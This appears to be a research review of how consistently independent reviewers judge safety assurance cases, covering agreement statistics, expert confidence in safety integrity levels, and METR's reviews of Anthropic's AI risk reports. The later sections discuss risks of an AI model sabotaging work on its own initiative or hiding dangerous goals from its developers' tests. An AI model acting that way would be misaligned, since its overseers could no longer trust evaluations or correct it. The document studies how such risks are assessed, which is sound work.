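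The reviewers' scores for "why" in the cruise control case show how kappa came out below zero. One reviewer gave a 0 to one defeater, a 1 to 19 and a 2 to 55. The other gave a 0 to one, a 1 to 24 and a 2 to 50. If their scores were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

(1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 0.570

They actually agreed on 42 of the 75, or 0.560, so kappa is (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) = −0.02.

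Most of the expected agreement comes from the top score, which one reviewer gave to 73% of the defeaters and the other to 67%. A common complaint about kappa is that it counts correct judgments as luck in such cases, and perhaps most of the defeaters really were well reasoned and both reviewers saw this. The older coefficient S would put chance agreement at only a third and give 0.34, which looks respectable.

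In this case, the two reviewers mostly marked down different defeaters. One scored 20 defeaters below the top score and the other scored 25 below it. Given that they agreed on 42 defeaters overall, they must have both marked down the same six or seven. If one of them had chosen 25 defeaters at random, the expected overlap would have been 20 × 25 / 75, or 6.7. So the reviewers don't seem to have been responding to the same thing when they judged a rationale to be weak. They did slightly better for CERN, where they marked down 32 and 28 defeaters with 12 or 13 in common, compared with about nine expected by chance.

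If we treat the defeaters that each reviewer marked down as a list of defects, agreement is between 15% and 18% for cruise control and between 25% and 28% for CERN. These percentages are similar to those from the fallacy study, but chance agreement is more likely here, because two people who each mark down about a third of a short list will often pick the same items. In the fallacy study's vertical separation case, reviewers highlighted passages across nine pages of diagrams. Random highlights would seldom overlap there, so the 14% agreement is probably well above chance.

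The experts in this experiment rated challenges to an argument, called defeaters, and not the argument itself. A defeater can include a specific and reasonable explanation of why a problem matters and still be wrong about the car. Two engineers could therefore disagree about how well GPT-4 explained its defeaters but agree about whether the cruise control argument succeeds. Viger and colleagues also asked the developers of each case whether the defeaters pointed to real problems, and the developers confirmed 25% of them as reasonable doubts or errors. This result helps assess the defeaters, but it doesn't compare the judgments of independent reviewers.

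The published accounts also differ on some numbers. Viger and colleagues give the total as 171 defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues write 171 in one place and 172 in another, and their two groups of 75 and 97 add up to 172. A difference of one defeater barely affects the kappas, but the number of reviewers could matter more. Rohlinger and colleagues mention two, while Viger (2025) mentions three in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk about the same research. If a third person also scored the defeaters, a different pair might have produced quite different kappas.

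### Confirming a defect and finding it

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the CERN case, appears to show far better agreement. Four engineers wrote the case from public documents. It has 506 elements, 105 of them defeaters. Three senior experts at CERN then reviewed it. They confirmed all 102 defeaters that the engineers had considered relevant, and judged that two of the three the engineers had dismissed were relevant too. They also turned three claims into defeaters and added one new defeater. By the study's count, the engineers had therefore found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%, with no false alarms.

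The CERN experts, however, were not working independently. Before they began, the engineers had presented the argument to them in detail and given them the list of defeaters, already sorted into categories. The 94% shows that the experts accepted what the engineers had found and had little to add, but it does not show which defects they would have found without the list. Greenwell's two reviewers worked separately and produced very different lists, yet each also accepted nearly everything on the other's list, so recognising a defect that someone else has described is evidently much easier than finding it.

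The CERN experts disagreed with the engineers about how well the existing documents dealt with the doubts, and moved 27 of the 105 defeaters to another category. Every change treated the doubt as either better dealt with or more relevant than the engineers had thought. Often the experts knew of information that the engineers had not seen. Viger and colleagues report the three experts' feedback as a group, so one cannot tell how far the three agreed.

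Viger also describes a trial in which eight practitioners developed assurance cases with a language model's help. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of the same total, about 47% came from both. That is more than the reported overlap between the two reviewers in any of the three safety cases, but it compares people with software, and somebody had to decide when two differently worded defeaters were the same.

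### Software reviewers, and a shared list of what to look for

Language models can disagree with each other as much as people do. In *LLMs as Judges*, four models reviewed four assurance cases and scored them from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors) on each of four criteria. The researchers ran every review five times and tried three kinds of prompt. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was negative in nine of twelve comparisons. The models' mean scores all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but models can have the same average while giving their bad scores to different cases.

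These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the models were. Fleiss' kappa counts a one-point difference in scores as heavily as a four-point difference, and DeepSeek-R1 was generally harsher than the other three models. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do. The study also compares scores rather than lists of defects. However, two of its cases contain something close to planted defects, because they give the same identifier to more than one element, which GSN forbids. The models sometimes failed to list all the duplicates even when instructed to.

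Giving reviewers the same list of things to look for could make their findings more alike. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, say that the search for defeaters has no standard structure and depends on reviewers' varying expertise. They reviewed twenty years of literature and sorted the defeaters they found into seven broad groups, including logical fallacies, doubts about the evidence and deliberate attacks. For the fallacies, they largely reused the types from the 2006 study.

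Gohar and colleagues leave user trials to later work, so they do not yet know whether two reviewers using the same list of categories would report more of the same defects. They see a risk that people who stick to the categories will become less creative and overlook new kinds of problems.

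## Whether independent reviewers reach the same confidence

Reviewers who report different defects could still be equally confident that a system is safe. In an experiment published in 2007, twelve experts judged how often the same safety function would fail, and three were far more pessimistic than the rest. Reviews of the AI company Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026 show more agreement, since the reviewers endorsed nearly all of the main conclusions. But they gave their confidence in words, did not work separately, and in one case accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that was not in the report.

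### Twelve experts and one safety function

A safety function such as an emergency shutdown does nothing most of the time, so engineers measure its reliability by the probability that it fails when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 groups these probabilities into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, a SIL 2 function between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 times, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

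Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, report an experiment with twelve experts from several European countries. All of them were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing and assessing such systems. They gave their judgments at four points:

1. After a 20-minute presentation about a safety-critical system and one of its safety functions. The example came from Cemsis, a European nuclear research project.
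2. After each expert had asked for more information and privately received whatever was available.
3. After a presentation to the whole group of everything that any of them had received.
4. After a Delphi phase, in which they could discuss their decisions with one another.

Three of the experts were "doubters", who expressed their doubts by giving the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better.

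Bloomfield and colleagues do not discuss how the judgments changed from one phase to the next. The experts had different information in the second phase and the same information in the third, so comparing the two phases could have shown how much of their disagreement came from unequal information.

If a company had picked two of these twelve experts at random as its reviewers, it would have had a 41% chance of getting one doubter and one expert from the larger group (27 of the 66 possible pairs). With three reviewers, the chance of at least one doubter would have been 62%. But the panel is small, so even if it were a random sample of safety experts, the true share of doubters could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

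The experts also heard presentations instead of reviewing a complete assurance case, so they may have disagreed more or less than reviewers who have weeks to read one. They all judged a single system, so we cannot calculate an intraclass correlation from the results. The paper gives no true failure rate, so we cannot tell whether the doubters were too pessimistic or the others too trusting.

### How one best estimate leads to two levels

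Bloomfield and colleagues use the experiment mainly to support a point about the shape of experts' uncertainty. The larger group was 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, the upper limit for SIL 2. Yet the failure probability implied by the group's beliefs was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1.

To see how both can be true, suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the function fails 0.3% of the time and a 10% chance that it fails 7.3% of the time. The average is

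0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.073 = 0.01

The average matters because it is the expert's own probability that the function will fail the next time it is needed. In this example, almost three quarters of the average comes from the unlikely bad possibility.

A failure probability cannot be lower than zero but it can be many times higher than expected, so extra doubt mostly stretches the range of possibilities upward. Bloomfield and colleagues represent this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. If μ is the centre of the bell curve and σ is its width, then

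most likely value = exp(μ − σ²)

average = exp(μ + σ²/2)

and dividing one by the other gives

average ÷ most likely value = exp(1.5σ²)

If there is no doubt, σ is 0 and the average equals the most likely value. When σ is 1.2, the average is nearly nine times the most likely value.

In the table below, the most likely value stays at 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band, and only the amount of doubt changes. The averages of 0.004 and 0.010 are examples from the paper, and the other two rows are calculated with the same formulas.

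| Confidence that the function is SIL 2 or better | Average failure probability | Level of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004 | SIL 2 |
| 86% | 0.006 | SIL 2 |
| 67% | 0.010 | Boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1 |
| 48% | 0.020 | SIL 1 |

Suppose Reviewer C's beliefs match the top row and Reviewer D's match the bottom row. If a manager asks for their best estimates, both say 0.003 and seem to agree. If the manager asks which level the function meets on average, C says SIL 2 and D says SIL 1. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. D might trust the test data, or the model used to analyse it, less than C does.

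The result does not depend heavily on the log-normal distribution. Bloomfield and colleagues repeated some of the calculations with another skewed distribution, the gamma, and found little difference. With a symmetric distribution, extra doubt would leave the average unchanged.

As a rule of thumb, safety assessors treat a function as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but is uncertain. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, doubts about how the protection system's software was developed weakened the claim about the system's reliability by a factor of ten. If only one of two reviewers has lowered the level or claim in this way, they will report different levels even if they believe the same things about the system.

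Comparing reviewers' confidence percentages can also be misleading. In the log-normal model, a reviewer with a best estimate of 0.003 and 90% confidence in SIL 2 has an average failure rate of about 0.005. The larger group in the experiment was about as confident, but its average was 0.01, so its members must have had a different best estimate or given more weight to very high failure rates.

Bloomfield and colleagues also calculate a worst case, for experts who will say only how confident they are that the failure probability is below some limit. If the limit is y and the expert's doubt is x, the average can be as high as

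x + y − xy

Two reviewers could both report 90% confidence in SIL 2 while one expected about a hundred times as many failures as the other. SIL 2 allows a failure probability of up to 0.01. In the worst case, the function fails with probability 0.01 if the reviewer is right and always fails if the reviewer is wrong, so the overall failure probability is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109, which is too high even for SIL 1. In the best case, the function never fails if the reviewer is right and fails just over 1% of the time if the reviewer is wrong, so the overall probability is about 0.001.

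Tests can reduce this kind of disagreement, because failure-free operation counts most heavily against the highest failure rates. The expert above gave a 90% chance to a failure rate of 0.3% and a 10% chance to a rate of 7.3%. Suppose a doubter thinks the two rates are equally likely. The expert's average failure rate is then 1.0% and the doubter's is 3.8%. If the function works in 50 realistic tests in a row, the averages fall to about 0.3% and 0.5%, both well inside SIL 2, because a function with the higher failure rate would have only about a 2% chance of passing all 50.

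### Two reviews of Anthropic's pilot report

No comparable series of tests exists for the risk that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe, so reviewers of AI developers' safety arguments have to rely more on judgment. In October 2025, Anthropic published an argument about "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4, along with two reviews. Sabotage here means harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

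Bowman (2025), who co-wrote the report, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the company called it a "risk report" because "safety case" implies more rigour in other fields than AI safety can yet offer. But the roughly 60-page document has the main parts of an assurance case. It contains three general claims about the model's abilities and goals, followed by separate arguments that each of nine pathways to catastrophe carries little risk.

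Anthropic (2025) concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". It gives no number because the authors did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough for them to agree on one. Two reviewers could therefore endorse this conclusion without noticing that they disagree, if one takes "very low" to mean a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean 1 in 1,000,000.

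The reviewers were an Anthropic team that tests the company's arguments about its models' behaviour, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes both reviews as endorsing the assessment of the level of risk but raising doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Bowman says that the internal team disagreed with some of the framings and METR with some of the details. That suggests their lists of defects were not identical, but the description is too brief to show how much they overlapped.

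METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is useful because it separates three things that a single verdict would combine:

- **Information:** whether the authors clearly explained the evidence for a claim, or left gaps that they could easily have filled.
- **Rigour:** whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether the authors were realistic about its strength.
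- **Agreement:** whether METR believed that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supported the claim.

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two, which were about the model's limited ability to deceive and its lack of dangerous goals. It had significant concerns about the rigour of the reasoning for three claims and about the information for three. METR had both concerns about the top claim but still agreed with it.

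An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, a few of them new. None of these was "critical", METR's term for an issue likely to affect the report's key conclusion. Someone who reviewed the first draft would therefore have listed many more defects than someone who reviewed the final text, even if they had the same standards and both agreed with the conclusion. Anyone comparing defect lists should check that the reviewers read the same version.

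Ten of the 12 remaining issues were about reasoning and two were about missing information. Several resemble the fallacies that Greenwell's reviewers found in the older safety cases. For example, METR thought that one claim about "complex" tasks did not specify how complex they had to be, that one piece of evidence had almost no bearing on the claim it was meant to support, and that the authors overstated the strength of some of their tests.

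METR also obtained new evidence. Anthropic had told METR that a certain influence on the model's training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the claim might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

The review process improved the report but made the two reviews less useful as a test of whether independent reviewers agree. METR had read a draft of the internal review. Both teams went through several rounds of revision with the authors, and a few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts. If the teams had disagreed strongly at the start, they would have had many chances to persuade each other, directly or through the authors' changes. Greenwell's reviewers, by contrast, read the arguments separately before comparing notes.

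A reviewer's confidence can also change without changing their verdict of "agree". METR reports that one of its disagreements slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. A reviewer whose confidence falls from 99% to 95%, for example, may give the same verdict even though their doubt has grown from 1% to 5%.

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more critical but reached almost the same verdict. It concerns a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found significant problems with the reasoning for 8 of 15 claims. It was "uncertain" about one of the report's four key claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

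METR's confidence in the conclusion came partly from evidence outside Anthropic's argument. The public had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without any major incident or dramatic new display of ability, and METR writes that it would have been less confident without this.

### Accepting a conclusion and accepting its argument

This difference was more important in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published the report in February 2026. The section is about the danger that AI could take over research and development and make progress dangerously fast, in AI or in other fields. The central argument has three parts:

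1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not able, or nearly able, to fully automate research in the key fields.
2. This is enough to consider the risk low for now.
3. Therefore, the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low.

METR agreed with the first and third statements but was uncertain about the second, which links them. It pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be among the first fields to become dangerous in this way, since it served as an early indicator for the others.

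METR agreed with the first statement but thought the report supported it poorly. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven employees initially thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The company said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

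That explanation may well be right, since people who interpret a question differently often give different answers. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk, and METR thought this could bias the result. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured these employees strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so it would have been more accurate to report that 15 employees thought it unlikely and one did not say.

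The answer "unlikely" covered any probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was 49%, so even 15 identical answers were weak evidence that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting people give any percentage. It also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of its earlier experiments on developers' productivity.

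METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, especially its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any relevant field.

So METR's review amounts to an acceptance if the question is whether the risk is very low, and to a rejection if the question is whether the report shows that the risk is very low. These answers are consistent. Suppose the assurance case for the warehouse cart contains only a few poorly documented braking trials, but a reviewer knows that 500 identical carts have run safely in similar warehouses for years. The reviewer can reasonably believe that the cart is safe and still send the case back to its author.

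Disagreement is easy to measure wrongly when reviewers answer different questions. If one reviewer judges the cart and another judges the argument, they may return opposite verdicts even if they agree about both. Two reviewers may also both write "accept" when only one of them thinks the argument works. A study of agreement, or a rule for approval, needs to specify which question the reviewers are answering.

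The same confusion may have affected the 2007 experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the three doubters expressed their doubt by giving a very high failure rate. These experts may have expected the system to fail often, but some may have meant only that they hadn't seen enough evidence to justify a low number. A separate rating for the evidence, like METR's, would have helped to distinguish these two opinions.

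Outside knowledge can also change how severe a reviewer judges a defect to be. METR classified none of the problems in the automated research section as critical, but it writes that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it. Two reviewers could therefore find the same defect, and one could call it critical while the other called it significant, only because the second had seen the model in use.

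METR's outside evidence is more reassuring about some claims than others. If Claude Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, many of its users would have had a reason to try, and somebody would probably have reported a success. Months without such a report are fairly good evidence that it could not. A few weeks without a major incident are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model could be quite likely to cause a catastrophe eventually and still do nothing remarkable in its first weeks.

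The table below compares METR's ratings in the three reviews. The reasoning and information columns give the number of claims with at least one significant issue.

| METR's review | Claims rated | Problems with reasoning | Problems with information | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, after revision | 16 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, before revision | 15 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
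| Automated research section, with expected revisions | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because METR rated the documents at different stages and chose which claims to include. In the original version of the automated research review, METR (2026) also had a significant issue with the information, because Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a "no". METR dropped this issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary. The correction improved the rating for information but did not change METR's agreement with the conclusion.

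METR agreed with the main conclusion about the level of risk in all three cases, possibly because the risk was very low each time. But because the verdict was always the same, it gives little information about whether METR and another reviewer would agree on a more dangerous model. METR's ratings of the reasoning vary more, so comparing those between reviewers would probably be more informative than comparing verdicts.

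The internal reviews do not provide an independent comparison for these later reports, because METR had seen a draft of the internal review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the automated research section.

### A disagreement about a threshold

METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

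Anthropic and METR seem to have disagreed over a small difference in numbers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a better description than "less than two".

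A factor of 1.97 is practically the same as a factor of 2, just as an average failure probability of 0.0099 is practically the same as 0.0101. But when a threshold turns estimates into a yes or a no, two reviewers whose estimates almost match can give opposite answers. Two reviewers with estimates of 1.1 and 1.9 would both answer that the models have not reached the threshold, even though their estimates are much further apart. When an estimate is close to a threshold, comparing the reviewers' estimates and ranges shows more about how far they agree than comparing their verdicts.

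Different reviewers of the August report also had different evidence. For the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data from Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a lighter review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report. If these two groups had judged the same claim and reported different levels of confidence, their unequal access alone could have explained the difference.

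Uncertainty about automated research remained even with more access. METR's staff write in their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside reviewers cannot repeat the assessment to see whether they reach the same confidence.

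## Why reviewers of the same argument differ

Suppose one reviewer of the cart argument reports that it leaves out battery fires, and another does not. The second reviewer may have overlooked the omission, thought it too minor to report, or read a document that rules out battery fires. Comparing their lists of defects would not reveal which. Researchers and practitioners have proposed several causes of disagreement, but their evidence is mostly interviews and small observational studies. No published experiment on assurance arguments seems to have isolated any one cause.

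### Unstated standards

Many reviewers judge evidence by standards they have never written down. Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues (2014), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence*, summarise earlier interviews about how safety experts assess evidence. Experienced experts often started with an overall opinion of whether the evidence was complete and appropriate. When questioned further, they gave reasons, such as how the evidence had been produced, with what techniques, and by whom. The experts differed substantially in how they carried out an assessment.

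Two reviewers can then disagree about a piece of evidence while agreeing on every fact about it. Suppose both read the report on the cart's 200 braking trials, and both give the test procedure 90 out of 100, the testers 40 and the measuring tools 80. One reviewer cares most about the procedure and gives it 60% of the weight, with 20% for each of the others. (Nair and colleagues use these weights in an example.) The other cares most about the testers and gives them the 60%. With a simple weighted average, their overall scores are

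0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 78

0.2 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 58

If neither reviewer has stated these weights, they may argue about the trials for some time before discovering that they disagree about testers.

Nair and colleagues propose to make such reasons explicit by asking the assessor about each factor separately. They built a list of factors from the interviews, then compared it with 16 checklists from the aerospace, avionics, railway and defence industries. The checklists contained three factors that the list lacked, including the expected structure of each type of evidence. A reviewer who follows a checklist may therefore mark down things that a reviewer relying on experience never considers. Six of the nine practitioners who gave opinions on the resulting tool expected it to make assessments more accurate. The researchers did not test whether two assessors using the tool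 would agree more often.

Other interviews also point to personal standards. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people. All of them used review, and nine named subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence. But "subjectivity" could cover almost any cause of disagreement, including vague claims and differences in knowledge.

Reviewers may even disagree about what a safety case is for. For *The many faces of safety cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 35 experts from 17 companies, most of them Norwegian or Swedish. All ten companies that gave a reason for writing safety cases said it was to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. One company claimed that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the developers worked. A reviewer checking for compliance could easily pass a case that someone looking for proof of safety would reject. This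 is a guess, because the companies were explaining why they write safety cases, not how they review them.

Written standards also leave some room for disagreement. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, two assessors used a published rubric to score security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score to 18 of 30 controls, differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on one. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 when a one-level difference earned two thirds of full credit and 0.73 when it earned eight ninths.

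Most of the disagreements were about controls that were described in a document but left nothing an assessor could inspect. For example, a project's documentation might say that the developers scan their code for vulnerabilities, while nothing in the files shows that a failed scan would block a release. Assessors can reasonably disagree about whether to give credit for such a description. Because no second pair of assessors worked without the rubric, this observational evidence can't show how much the rubric helped.

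### What reviewers know

A reviewer who has never run a web service may not realise what can go wrong with one. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, Kuramitsu (2015) describes how people with different backgrounds reviewed each other's claims about ASPEN, a website where students write and submit computer programs. The reviewers were a developer, an operator, an instructor from another institution who represented the users, and Kuramitsu, who owned the system, with no regulator involved.

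The developer went first and claimed, among other things, that the system would never lose a student's work. The evidence was that ASPEN kept the work in a version-control repository. The operator, who had more than ten years' experience of running web services, objected that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. It was too late to change the design, so the operator agreed to make regular backups instead. In all, the operator raised nine objections before the service started.

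The operator then argued that the service would run reliably. The instructor and the owner asked for a help desk but otherwise trusted the operator and raised no objections. This review led to two revisions, compared with ten for the earlier review of the developer's claims. Kuramitsu attributes the difference to the reviewers' expertise.

The operator claimed that the servers could "scale out", meaning that it could add machines to handle more traffic. Nobody had tested this with real traffic, and no reviewer objected. The server later went down during a class, and the operator took three weeks to work out that traffic had grown too fast for the servers. The argument had assumed 100 students working from home, with at most five online at once, but about 40 students in a classroom were using the site at the same time.

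The instructor was well placed to know that a whole class might log on at once, and the operator to know how that would affect the servers, but neither seems to have connected the two facts. Ranking reviewers from less to more expert is therefore too simple, because a defect may be visible only to someone who knows about both teaching and servers.

The revision counts are weak evidence for Kuramitsu's explanation. They appear to count saved versions between the first draft and the agreement, and one version can contain several corrections or none. The developer's argument may also have been worse to begin with. Most of its evidence was reports of other people's experience that the developer had found on the internet, and some claims had no evidence.

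Incentives are another possible explanation. The operator would have to cope with any mistakes the developer made, and demanded so much evidence that the owner often had to mediate. Kuramitsu points out that users had a similar reason to be strict with the operator and still found nothing, which supports expertise as the explanation. However, the developer was also supposed to review the operator's claims, and a programmer might have been expected to ask for evidence that the servers could scale. Perhaps the developer had the knowledge but little reason to use it. The project also called objections "risks" to make people more willing to raise them, so Kuramitsu evidently thought some reviewers might notice a problem and keep quiet.

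Reviewers may differ because of their training in logic as well as their knowledge of the system. Greenwell's study of fallacies had two reviewers, and the one who reported all five red herrings had the stronger background in logic, though two reviewers are far too few to establish a link.

### The notation

A diagram makes some defects easier to see. A GSN claim without evidence has an empty space below it, whereas a reader of prose has to remember that the promised evidence never appeared. But a box in a diagram holds only about a sentence, and the author may leave out reasoning that a paragraph would have contained. Readers who rarely use GSN may also mistake an assumption for a supported claim.

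No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same assurance argument in different notations and compared the defects they found. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports an experiment on whether the notation influences how authors structure the argument. Even if authors wrote the same argument in every notation, reviewers might still find more of its defects in one notation than in another.

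*LLMs as Judges* describes prose arguments as prone to unclear English, ambiguity and cross-references that interrupt the reasoning, and treats graphical notation as the solution. Graphical notation probably does help with cross-references, but its effect on ambiguity is doubtful, since "acceptably safe" is just as vague in a diagram, and Greenwell's reviewers found ambiguous language in GSN diagrams.

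Those reviewers reported far more fallacies in the vertical separation case, which was in GSN, than in the longer Opalinus Clay case, which was in bulleted text. The two cases also had different authors and subjects, so the difference may have nothing to do with notation. If notation did contribute, diagrams might either expose fallacies or encourage authors to commit them.

Practitioners have mixed opinions of assurance case diagrams. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people, two of whom assessed systems for a US federal agency. Four said the diagrams were easy to understand, but the participants rated the difficulty of navigating and understanding large assurance cases, especially graphical ones, as the most important challenge. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and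 tables. One safety analyst used small amounts of GSN alongside text and tables, and found on rereading that the diagrams showed what the text and tables were supposed to justify.

Lack of familiarity may be fairly easy to fix. The ASPEN participants were new to assurance cases, and after a lecture of about an hour none of them had difficulty reading GSN. They still overlooked the claim about scaling, so being able to read a diagram is not enough to find what is wrong with it. Regular practice might make more of a difference, but reviewers may not get it, since the companies in Stålhane and Myklebust's interviews presented safety cases as diagrams, structured text, unstructured text and spreadsheets.

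### Vague claims

Reviewers can also differ because the author leaves them to decide what a claim means. Suppose A and B both believe there is a 60% chance that the cart causes no more than one serious injury in 10,000 years of operation, and a 95% chance that it causes no more than one in 1,000 years. If A takes "acceptably safe" to mean the 1,000-year target and B takes it to mean the 10,000-year target, A will report 95% confidence and B will report 60%. The disagreement would disappear if the author stated the target.

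The evidence that this happens is observational. For example, Anthropic reported that some of its surveyed employees had different thresholds in mind, and METR's ratings were answers to different questions. Neither case shows how much agreement would improve if an author removed the vagueness.

Words that are precise to an author may be vague to a reader from another profession. Stålhane and Myklebust's interviewees thought it especially important to use the readers' own vocabulary throughout a safety case. They also said that dividing a claim into subclaims is a problem because there are several ways to do it and the choice seems subjective, and none of them had a solution to this.

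How an argument divides its top claim can affect what a reviewer notices. The cart argument divides its top claim by hazard, into hitting people and shedding loads. A reviewer who would have divided it by activity, into loading, driving and charging, will look for a subclaim about charging and probably think of battery fires. A reviewer who accepts the division by hazard has nothing to prompt that thought. Similarly, Stålhane and Myklebust report that companies with different methods of safety analysis identify different dangerous events, write different safety cases and may reach different conclusions about what is acceptable.

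### Unequal access to evidence

Reviewers with the same standards and background knowledge can disagree because one of them has read more. Suppose A and B agree on what "acceptably safe" means and both start out 60% confident. Only A then sees a test report, and results this good are twelve times as likely if the cart is acceptably safe as if it isn't. A's odds rise from 60:40 to 720:40, which is about 95%, while B stays at 60%. This is the same gap that the vague claim produced, so the safety manager cannot tell from the two percentages alone which problem to fix.

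The evidence for this cause is observational. For example, the CERN experts reclassified defeaters because they knew of information that the engineers lacked. The 2007 experiment with twelve experts could have tested this cause directly, but the paper doesn't discuss how their judgments changed as they shared information.

Reviewers may lack evidence even when nobody is withholding it. Only eight of the 17 companies in Stålhane and Myklebust's interviews kept records that linked the parts of a product to the parts of its safety case. Without such records, a reviewer who doesn't know the people who ran the braking trials may be unable to tell that the trials used an old version of the software. Cheng and colleagues' participants also complained of incomplete information, which they blamed on flawed safety requirements, insufficient testing and poor links between documents.

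Reviewers can still disagree when they have equal access to the evidence. The two security assessors worked from identical frozen copies of it but scored 40% of the controls differently. Greenwell's reviewers also produced very different lists from the same pages.

### No rule for when to stop

A reviewer can nearly always find another objection by reading for another hour. Suppose an argument has ten defects, and each hour a reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each remaining defect. After two hours the reviewer has found on average 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the defects, and after eight hours 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%. The table shows roughly how much two equally skilled reviewers would agree.

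| Hours spent by the two reviewers | Defects each finds, on average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 22% |
| 2 and 8 | 3.6 and 8.3 | 34% |
| 8 and 8 | 8.3 and 8.3 | 71% |

Reviewers agree less when they stop at different times, and also when they both stop early. A company that made both reviewers stop after two hours would get the lowest agreement in the table, even though its rule was consistent. Real defects vary in difficulty, so extra hours would probably add less than they do here.

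Reviewers also need to know when to stop reporting. In the vertical separation case, only one of Greenwell's two reviewers flagged every repeat of a faulty inference, which greatly lowered their measured agreement. Of all the causes, this one has the clearest observed example, because the published account describes what each reviewer did.

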